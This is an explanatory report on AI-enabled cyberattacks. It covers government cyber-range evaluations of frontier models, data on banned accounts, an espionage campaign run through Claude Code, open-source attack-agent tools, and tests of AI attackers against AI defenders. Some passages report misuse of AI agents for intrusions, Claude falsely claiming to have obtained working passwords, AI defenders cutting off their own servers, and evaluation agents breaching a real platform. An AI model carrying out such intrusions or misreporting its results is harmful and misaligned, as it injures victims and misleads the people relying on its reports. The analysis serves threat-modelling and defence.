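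The models' safeguards also hindered participants. The model refused a request from half of those with AI, and 40% of that half (one in five of all participants with AI) needed three or more follow-ups.

Newer models have superseded all the ones in the trial, so its results no longer set an upper limit on what a novice can do with AI. If a model can complete an attack alone, a novice who can describe the goal and has unrestricted access to the model should succeed about as often as the model.

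### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether models can complete attacks alone. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step test. AISI reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version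 of Mythos Preview then also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
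| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In a long attack, small differences in reliability at each step greatly change how often the whole attack succeeds. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step with probability *p* would finish with probability *p*³². At 90% per step, it would finish only 3% of the time. Raising the success rate per step by about two percentage points, from 96.3% to 98.4%, would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

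The steps weren't equally hard, though. If they had been, Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts in April would have averaged about 12 steps, but they must have averaged about 18. A few hard steps later in the chain probably stopped most of them. Average progress is therefore a poor measure of danger. Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps but none of the attacks.

Models have improved faster than AISI forecast. The institute measures tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

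AISI expected its Zero Energy range to stay unsolved for longer than it did. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for ordinary business, administration and research. Earlier ranges contained a weak path that their builders had planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that this one had no planted path, so nobody knew in advance whether it could be solved.

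Both Astra models nevertheless solved it in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that its fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also did original security research and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

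### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, as the testers did in most of the exploit-building tests. The results therefore apply to an attacker who gets around the safeguards, steals a model, or waits for an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. On a set of 70 cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, criminals could download an equally capable model early in 2027. But AISI warns that the comparison doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

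Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). A security team would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra's. The next section covers how often real teams would notice. The lack of defenders is realistic for the dental practice, which has no security team.

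A mistake in the range's setup also gave the models more access than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected internal services without first compromising an outward-facing machine. Their perfect record of 23 successes is therefore evidence about what happens inside a network. It shows little about whether they could gain initial access, though they might have managed that too. The results apply most directly to an attacker who has bought access from a broker and starts from a similar position.

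Other conditions made the range easier to attack than the best-run networks. AISI had to disable one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The patches dated from before September, so they were at least ten weeks old when the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra began on 10 November. A delay that long is not especially unusual, given how slowly the organisations in Verizon's data patched.

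The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten equipment, which could bias the result in either direction. Most companies depend on cloud services, which the test didn't cover. But users and old equipment often create routes for an intruder, as ordinary logins did in the organisation studied in the Heat-ray paper. Without them, the test network may have been harder to cross than many bigger networks.

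The goal was also narrow, since each model only had to gain administrative control of the research zone. It didn't have to work out which research was valuable, copy it, or get anyone to pay.

Finally, these results come from one network. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat Zero Energy at least 78% of the time (with 95% confidence), but more runs there wouldn't show how it does on other networks. Irregular's separate set of end-to-end attack scenarios gives a broader picture. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of those attempts on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed every run on Zero Energy. A steady improvement can therefore look like a jump from zero to 100% when it is measured on a single range.

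AISI's estimate could also be too low. The institute acknowledges that the models might do better with improved supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy tests can't be used directly to update the findings of RAND's trial.

Even with these reservations, the price matters. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 organisations, the 900 smallest were worth attacking only if an attempt cost less than $200, so a price of $168 would put all 900 at risk. But the $168 pays only for running the model. The attacker must also get access to the victim, collect the ransom and accept the risk of getting caught.

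### What attackers asked Claude to do

Anthropic's records give some idea of what attackers use AI for, which the ranges don't measure. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts to the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic had banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques. Verizon's 2026 breach report puts the median at 15, based on 11 months of the same data, which Anthropic supplied.

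Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement.

The 6.5% is a share of all the accounts, including many whose owners presumably never broke into a network and so had no use for help with lateral movement. If only 100 of the owners did break in, the 54 would be more than half of those who could have used that help. The low percentage therefore doesn't show that AI rarely helps attackers once they are inside a network.

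The sample is also far from random. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map, which favours people who used Claude heavily and probably raises the median number of techniques. The sample leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't notice and those who used other companies' models or ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Claude may have refused some requests for help with live intrusions, in which case the data would understate demand for that help. The data end before the release of Mythos Preview.

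The trend is more useful than the levels because some of these biases stay roughly constant. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Requests related to exploring a victim's accounts became more common, while those for tool development and phishing became less common. One would expect these changes if attackers were starting to trust AI with live intrusions. Better detection may explain part of the increase, as Guru and colleagues concede. The rating adds up points for the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible impact. Guru and colleagues note that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

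The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The account with the highest possible score used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Its owner stood out by having Claude carry out the attack rather than only advise on it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

That account belonged to a group of spies whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to ordinary security-testing software. According to Guru and colleagues, the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude scouted the targets, got in, explored and moved between internal systems, and adapted to equipment it had not expected. It also gathered tens of thousands of internal records for the spies to take.

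People set the overall strategy, built the system that let Claude act, and directed the final step of copying the data to their own machine. In its original account, Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. It also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check its reports before relying on them.

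The number of intrusions a group can run depends heavily on the exact share of the work that AI does. If its members' time is the limit, the group can run five times as many intrusions when AI takes over 80% of the work, ten times as many at 90% and a hundred times as many at 99%. The few tasks that still need a person therefore matter more than all the ones AI has already taken over. One of these is checking the AI's output for false claims, which should take less time as models become more reliable.

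### The attacks on universities in 2026

A campaign against universities in East Asia left a rare record of AI agents' failures as well as their successes. In September 2026, Amazon's security researchers found an unprotected server running Cairn, a free tool that coordinates AI agents, and could read the operator's instructions and the agents' activity (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). The operator gave Cairn a list of internet addresses and asked it to gain control of the machines at those addresses. The agents planned and adjusted the attacks themselves.

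Most of the reported attempts failed. In one, the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours and made no progress, even after trying to exploit a well-known N-day vulnerability. In another, they spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 username and password combinations without finding one that worked.

The agents successfully attacked a machine running MONAI Label, free software that helps researchers prepare medical images for AI. They found and used a flaw that was in no public database. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that this took about 11 minutes, in a campaign of roughly 48 hours. Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day but only moderate confidence in a link to China, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). The software's maintainers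 have since fixed the flaw, and CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list on 23 November.

A second university ran the same software. The operator then took a larger role, giving the agents a connection into the university's network and directing them towards other machines there. The agents had found the zero-day by themselves, but the human operator decided how to exploit it further.

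This case supports the prediction by Carlini and colleagues that AI will make obscure software worth attacking. Few criminals would have paid an expert to study a tool for labelling medical images. Agents did the search in minutes, and nobody had to decide beforehand that the tool was worth the effort.

The agents' failures matter less to an attacker who will accept any university, and can move on to the next one, than to an attacker who needs a particular university. If the agents have an independent 5% chance against each target, they have a 64% chance of getting into at least one of 20 and a 99% chance with 100. The extra attempts mainly take more computing, although each one also risks detection.

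### What people still do

By the autumn of 2026, such attacks were no longer isolated. According to Greig, Google saw attackers use Cairn against American aerospace companies, and the security firm Gambit documented a criminal group that used it to break into online retailers. Attackers also used a similar tool, Artex, against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. The FBI warned that Artex can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported that the company's decoy servers captured traffic from criminals' Artex agents between 3 October and 5 November.

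In 2025, the spies had to build their own system for running Claude as an attacker. A year later, others could download one, because both tools are open-source. Operators therefore need less skill, at least if they can get a capable model to follow their instructions.

The known cases may make AI agents and their operators look less capable than they are. Amazon could study the university campaign only because the operator had left the server open to anyone, and the Artex records came from agents that had contacted decoys. More careful operators would leave less evidence, and their agents may fail less often. An attack also does not need a criminal operator. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models, though OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

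In the espionage and university cases, people chose the victims and made the decisions that followed a successful break-in. It isn't clear that the AI needed people to do this. Spies have good reason to control when data leaves a victim's network, because a mistake then could expose the whole operation. A criminal who cares less about exposure could let the AI decide.

People who stay involved by choice limit attacks only when their part takes up much of their time. Approving a data theft might take a few minutes, so one person could approve dozens a day. Providing a way into a second network, as the university operator did, can take much longer unless the attacker already has one or can buy it. An operator with agents as capable as Astra could also compromise more networks than they can search for valuable data or profit from.

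## How much does the need to stay hidden limit attacks?

Zero Energy had no security team, but on a real network somebody may notice an intruder and shut them out, or identify them afterwards. Operational security is an attacker's ability to prevent this. The need for it limits spies more than ransomware gangs, which have to hide for only a few hours or days. In the few published tests against active defenders, AI attackers were easy to notice but often hard to stop.

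### Three separate constraints

An attacker has to go unnoticed until they reach their goal, avoid identification afterwards, and keep their own servers, accounts and tools working. They can manage one of these and fail at another. For example, a gang that locks a dental practice's files overnight has gone unnoticed for long enough, even if police seize its servers a month later.

| Attacker | Going unnoticed | Keeping servers and tools working | Avoiding identification |
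|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | For months or years | Needs a link to the victim throughout | Useful, but the spy's own state offers protection |
| Ransomware gang | For hours or days | Must stay reachable until the victim pays | Vital for members whom police can arrest |
| State saboteur | Until the damage happens | Matters little afterwards | The state may accept blame, or even want it |

According to Google Cloud, the split between the first two rows became clearer in 2025, as criminals aimed for immediate impact and spies aimed for long-term access.

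### How long do intruders go unnoticed?

Investigators measure "dwell time", the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median at 14 days for intrusions the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. The security company Sophos found an overall median of three days, according to THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026), which attributes this to both faster attackers and faster defenders. The two companies have different clients, and Mandiant's figures cover targeted attacks, including many by spies.

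A short dwell time isn't always a sign of good defence, because the clock also stops when the attacker demands a ransom.

| Who first revealed the intrusion | All of Mandiant's cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim organisation | 52% | 41% |
| Another organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

So in at least 44% of the ransomware cases, the gang stayed hidden for as long as it wanted. The true share may be higher, because the 41% could include cases where staff noticed only when their files wouldn't open.

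For espionage, by contrast, the figure of 122 days is probably too low, because it can't include intrusions that remain undiscovered. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting access to network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days. In a case that long, a company that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days would have deleted the record of the break-in about ten months before discovering the intrusion.

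Criminals move much faster. Sophos found that intruders took 3.4 hours to reach the server that manages a company's accounts. Mandiant reports that when one group breaks in and another takes over, the median time before the second group has access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This drop reflects closer cooperation, in which the first group installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The 22 seconds doesn't measure how long attackers take to cause damage.

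Sophos also found that 88% of ransomware attacks and 79% of data thefts took place outside working hours. If working hours fill 40 of the week's 168 hours, 76% of attacks would fall outside them by chance, so the figure for data thefts is close to chance. But only 12% of ransomware attacks took place during working hours, half the 24% expected by chance, so gangs seem to prefer times when fewer people are watching.

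### AI attackers against active defenders

Researchers have published very few tests in which a defender tries to stop an AI attacker. *ZERO-APT* (2026) points out that earlier systems were tested on static targets that neither detected nor responded to them. Most of the data come from two studies by the security company Alias Robotics and its partners.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker with and without an AI defender. The tests used two networks, one imitating a technology company and the other, from a military exercise, imitating a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. It knew the network, had administrators' passwords and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

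| Network | Defender | Machines the attacker took over | Length of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 | 4.2 hours |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12.2 hours |
| Company | Small model | 11 | 4.8 hours |
| Military exercise | None | 16 | about 48 hours, over five sessions |
| Military exercise | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6.9 hours |
| Military exercise | Small model | 0 | 4.7 hours |

Early detection didn't determine the outcome. On the company network, the small model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But the small model left important passwords unchanged and eventually locked itself out. On the military network, Opus 4.6 noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. When the small model defended that network, it did little to stop the attack, which failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords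 and other protections.

In shorter tests on simpler networks, a defender in control of every machine stopped the attacker completely, at a cost of $1.31 to $6.41. On the larger of these networks, it did so by making every server unreachable, which would also have stopped a real company from working. A defender on only one of the 30 machines barely helped. The attacker captured 18 to 21 of 30 targets, compared with 20 with no defence. The paper's headline claim that defenders cut the attacker's success to 0% to 55% does not reflect these results.

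In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) followed this with 20 more runs on the same two networks. The attacker took over between two and 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the company network. Each of the ten runs on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The defender noticed the attacker in 17 of the 20 runs, after eight minutes to more than two hours. In one of the other three, the attacker controlled the whole company network within 84 minutes. The defender noticed after 21 minutes in one of the 17 runs but still lost four machines.

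The 85% detection rate applies to a noisy attacker and a defender with no other work. The attackers set off alarms by scanning the network and guessing passwords in bulk, and none used traditional methods of hiding. This doesn't prove that AI is bad at hiding. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a long-outdated model, it solved 40% of the operational security tasks but only 6% of the exploitation tasks. More recently, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading AI systems could adapt their attacks to get past the defences on individual machines.

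Another test used monitoring closer to what a real company might have. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, agents attacked a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems as the live one. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, though AISI gives no detection rate.

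Defenders can also exploit the attacking AI's weaknesses. In a 2024 experiment described in *LLM agents security duality* (2026), decoys placed in an AI attacker's path deceived it 95% of the time. Newer models may be harder to fool. Neither Alias Robotics study used an attacker as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so how well the strongest models do against an active defender is still largely unknown.

### Can AI outrun the defenders?

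Some alarms respond to particular actions, so an attacker who performs the same actions faster will still set them off. Speed then helps only by leaving defenders less time to respond. Suppose that the first alert comes a tenth of the way through an intrusion lasting *T* hours, and that the defenders take *R* hours from the alert to shut the intruder out. The attack succeeds if

0.9*T* < *R*

With a response time of eight hours, the attacker must finish in less than 8.9 hours. A person who needs four days would fail. GPT-6.2 Astra would also fail at the pace of its median run on Zero Energy (15.4 hours), but would succeed at the pace of its fastest (5.3 hours). If the alert comes on Friday evening and nobody deals with it until Monday morning, the response takes about 60 hours, so even GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours is fast enough.

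AI can speed up the response too. The Opus 4.6 defender on the military network needed 16 minutes from detection to containment. Against that defender, the attacker in this example would have to finish in under 18 minutes. How much attackers gain from speed therefore depends heavily on whether the victim lets software disconnect machines without waiting for a person. Many companies may be reluctant to do that, because AI defenders in these tests cut off their own servers.

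Sorting alerts also delays defenders. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real incidents, while human analysts typically recognise 85% to 90%. It also mistook 27% of 319 harmless alerts for incidents, which is within the usual human range. But 60% of the test's alerts were real, a higher share than at most companies. If ten of 10,000 alerts were real, the agent would catch nearly all ten and raise about 2,660 false alarms. A person or another AI would still have to investigate those before shutting anything down.

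Attackers who use AI may also need fewer accomplices. If each member of a gang has a 5% chance per year of exposing it, through an arrest or a quarrel, a gang of ten has about a 40% chance of being exposed each year, and a pair has about a 10% chance. Conti, then one of the largest ransomware gangs, was exposed in 2022 when someone with access to its internal chats published them.

Cheap attacks can put the attacker at risk if they share servers or tools, because one victim who notices can expose the whole operation. Suppose an attacker uses the same servers against 30 organisations, and each has an independent 5% chance of spotting them. The chance that at least one does is 79%. A larger campaign is also more likely to provoke the crackdown described earlier. Both effects matter more to a spy, who needs the servers for months, than to a gang that can finish in a weekend.

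### What can model providers see?

An attacker who replaces human accomplices with a commercial AI model lets the company that runs the model see the operation, sometimes across many victims at once. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* reports that the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude targeted about 30 organisations. Each victim could see only the activity on its own systems, but Anthropic could connect the attacks and judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind them. Google's threat analysts have similar records. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on their catalogue of more than 12,000 cases of AI use in cyber incidents, which includes the use of Gemini by state-linked groups from more than 20 countries.

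Providers can miss misuse, though, and they don't keep all user data. Czarniak reports that many providers block or slow automated attack testing by default. He also advises companies to insist on contracts that bar the provider from retaining any of their data. Such contracts protect trade secrets but would also leave less evidence if somebody misused the account.

Developers can see much less of how attackers use open-weight models. An attacker who runs one on their own computers has no account to ban, and the developer receives no record of the requests. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that developers' safeguards therefore fail against attackers who control such models.

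How much this matters depends on how capable the models are. The small model in the Alias Robotics tests captured none of the 164 targets on one set of networks. But the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's cyber tasks, and Opus 4.6 broke into the company network in every Alias Robotics run that had a defender. An attacker may therefore already be able to run an agent of that strength without any provider seeing it. Providers can still see attackers who use the strongest models, at least until open-weight models catch up.

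Defenders would then have to rely more on what they can see from the victims' side. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes decoys built to attract AI attackers, and verifiable credentials for AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure. Malicious agents presumably wouldn't have valid credentials, so the credentials may mainly help operators set legitimate traffic aside and concentrate on the rest.

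### Does identification deter attackers?

Investigators identify attackers partly by their habits, which AI may make easier to imitate. Balassone and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to behave like five known state-linked groups. On the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques it used appeared in the imitated group's ATT&CK profile. They conclude that individuals can now pass for state groups, which fundamentally undermines efforts to identify attackers by their techniques.

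The experiment doesn't go that far. A match of 55% to 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well each imitation fitted the other four groups, and all five began with the same steps. The result would be more convincing if experienced analysts had tried to name the culprit and failed. Analysts also normally have other evidence, such as payments, servers and informants, that imitating someone's techniques doesn't disguise.

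States often keep attacking even after they are correctly identified. In 2018 the United States charged officers of the Russian military intelligence unit known as APT28 with interfering in its 2016 election. The group kept working, and Google has since linked it to malware that uses language models. Officers protected by their own government risk little beyond being unable to travel abroad.

Criminals have more to fear, but only where police can reach them. British and American police have arrested several members of Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers. American prosecutors named and charged the alleged leader of the ransomware gang LockBit in May 2024, but he was a Russian living beyond their reach. AI may let many more novices break into networks, and those who live in countries with cooperative police will still have to hide who they are.

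Takedowns can hurt a gang without an arrest. Police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024. The gang had a new site within days, but Britain's National Crime Agency reported in May that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%. Some of its partners presumably moved to other gangs, so total attacks probably fell by less. Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread malware, returned about ten months after police took it over in January 2021. These cases are better evidence about disruption than about deterrence, because police records don't include people who stayed out of crime for fear of arrest.

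AI could shorten the disruption. If a takedown keeps a gang from attacking for 90 days in a year and AI cuts the rebuilding time to nine days, the gang can attack on 356 days instead of 275, or 29% more. But new software can't restore the trust of partners who suspect police have read their messages.

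## What turns an intrusion into harm?

An intruder can control every computer at a dental practice and leave without the dentist losing any money or appointments. The harm depends on what the intruder does next. AI can help with the work done at a keyboard, but the remaining step often depends on people or machines outside the victim's network.

| Ending | What remains after the break-in | Could AI do it? |
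|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Getting the victim to pay | It can negotiate, but it can't make a criminal's promise believable |
| Theft of money | Moving the money before anyone freezes it, then making it spendable | It can make the transfers, but somebody has to accept the money |
| Theft of secrets | Finding the valuable ones and using them | It can search, but the use depends on who receives them |
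| Disruption | Stopping something people need and keeping it stopped | Mostly yes |
| Physical damage | Understanding the machinery and getting past its safety systems | In part, and most easily with simple, mass-produced equipment |

### Extortion

Nearly 70% of ransomware victims refused to pay, according to Verizon's 2026 figures, as given in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). The median payment was $139,875, down from $150,000 a year earlier.

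Other sources give different numbers. Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortion, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of its cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. The median payment was $400,000. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid, with a median of $769,000. Attackers encrypted data in only 56% of attacks, so if none of the other victims paid, the overall rate was 27%, close to Verizon's. The medians are harder to reconcile, presumably because the companies see victims of different sizes, so a threat model should take the payment rate and the amount from the same source.

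Ransomware gangs are attacking more victims without earning more. The number of victims rose by 50% in 2025, while total payments fell from $892 million to $820 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. That is 39% less per victim. The payments are estimates by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, which may revise the 2025 total to more than $900 million, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Even then, payments per victim would have fallen by about a third. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the number of victims reached a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026.

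The record of the gang CL0P shows that a zero-day can be worth little when victims refuse to pay. In each of five campaigns, CL0P exploited a zero-day in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once, then tried to extort each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid in the first four.

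| Software | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number that paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | about 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |

Coveware concludes that the economics got worse with each campaign. But it estimates, based only on cases it handled, that MOVEit had the most paying victims, because the campaign's scale made up for the low share of victims who paid. In the Cleo campaign, scale did not make up for it. The exploit for the first campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, so AI that finds such flaws would save a gang that expense but would not make victims more likely to pay.

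AI could search stolen files for the most embarrassing documents, which might put more pressure on victims. CL0P's fifth campaign, in 2025, is evidence against a large effect. The gang stole data from Oracle's business software that was often sensitive, and victims generally couldn't work out what it had taken. Coveware considers these ideal conditions for extortion, yet it found that victim engagement and payment were among the lowest of any CL0P campaign.

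The underlying problem for gangs is that victims have to trust them to delete stolen data, and even a persuasive AI negotiator can't prove that no other copy exists. When police took over LockBit's servers in 2024, they found data the gang had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a similar case from June 2026, in which somebody reportedly paid for the deletion of data stolen from the software company Klue, but a separate criminal group had samples of it.

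AI might help more with extortion that takes a lot of work per victim. The Silent Ransom Group phones people at law firms, sometimes sends impostors to their offices, and threatens to publish clients' secrets. Coveware reports that the group has secured large payments this way. AI could make the calls and read the files, so such a gang could pursue many more firms until those firms also learn to refuse to pay. A leak of the group's internal chats has already identified victims who had paid to keep their incidents quiet.

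### Turning stolen money into spendable money

Theft doesn't require persuading a victim. On 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, most of it in around 20 minutes, according to Reuters' *World’s biggest crypto heist* (2026). In Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026), Binance said the break-in may have started with an engineer's hacked laptop. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that American investigators blamed a North Korean group and urged the industry to block its transactions.

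The thieves had a harder time keeping the money than taking it. More than half of it was in stablecoins, digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, and the companies that issue these coins can freeze them. One issuer, Tether, froze stolen coins on one blockchain 37 minutes after they reached the thieves, according to 品傳媒's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026). By 2 November, about 44% of the total, or $2.85 billion, had been frozen or seized. The thieves had exchanged stablecoins worth about $786 million before the freezes took effect.

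The blockchain analysis company Elliptic followed the rest through some 12,000 wallets in less than four days. It found no evidence that AI agents were making decisions. The transfers had fixed intervals, preset amounts and blind retries, which are typical of ordinary scripts. They also paused in a pattern that resembled human working hours. Elliptic expected the thieves to take months to cash out through brokers who trade privately. On 22 November, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft.

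Faster software might help thieves move coins before issuers freeze them, but it would also help issuers freeze them sooner. The limit set by brokers is harder to overcome because they have to find people willing to exchange spendable money for stolen coins. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The year's ransom payments equal 1% of the $82 billion, so laundering capacity probably doesn't limit ransomware as a whole, though a new gang may lack contacts. The $3.6 billion left unfrozen after the Binance theft equals 22% of what the Chinese-language networks handled in a year, which helps explain why cashing out takes so long.

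### Smart contracts

A smart contract holds money itself, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one can take the money immediately, without having to move through a network or persuade a victim.

In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in simulation on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws and built exploits worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

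The profit was small because the flawed contracts held little money. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. If GPT-5's costs fell by the same percentage, the same search would cost around $1,000 and make a profit of about $2,700. Even if the search were free, the profit from those two exploits could not exceed $3,694. The researchers found no meaningful link between an exploit's complexity and its revenue, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held.

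Newer models are better at this. The strongest model in the 2025 study, Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of 20 contracts that thieves had robbed after its training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview later exploited all 12 contracts in the similar test described earlier. The model's simulated takings are a poor guide to what a thief could earn by searching new contracts, because the test included only contracts that people had already found worth robbing. Still, contracts that hold large sums sometimes have flaws. In November 2025 a thief took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies.

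In smart contracts, AI vulnerability discovery can lead almost directly to harm, limited by how much money is badly protected. A thief who steals a large amount still has to launder it.

### Theft of secrets

A stolen document is useless to a spy until somebody recognises its importance. The group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 gathered tens of thousands of internal records, and probably only a few of them mattered. Sorting them used to take analysts who knew the language and the subject. AI can do much of this sorting cheaply, as Carlini and colleagues' search of the Enron emails showed.

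Using a secret is harder to automate than stealing it. A rival manufacturer needs engineers and a factory to benefit from a stolen design, and a government gains only if the information changes a decision. AI will therefore probably make more secrets worth stealing without making the best ones much more valuable. Threat modelers will struggle to measure this, because the victim may never learn who used the information or how much harm it did.

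### Disruption and physical damage

An attacker who only wants to cause disruption doesn't need to persuade anyone, launder money or read stolen data. An intruder with administrative control of a network can usually lock or erase most of it. Both Astra models gained such control of their target zone in AISI's Zero Energy test. The main limits on disruption are how many capable people want to cause it and how quickly victims recover.

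To damage an industrial plant, an attacker has to understand its machinery as well as control its computers. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Its makers designed it for that plant's equipment, and it did little damage to the many other computers it infected. In December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after months inside the electricity companies' networks. Staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand.

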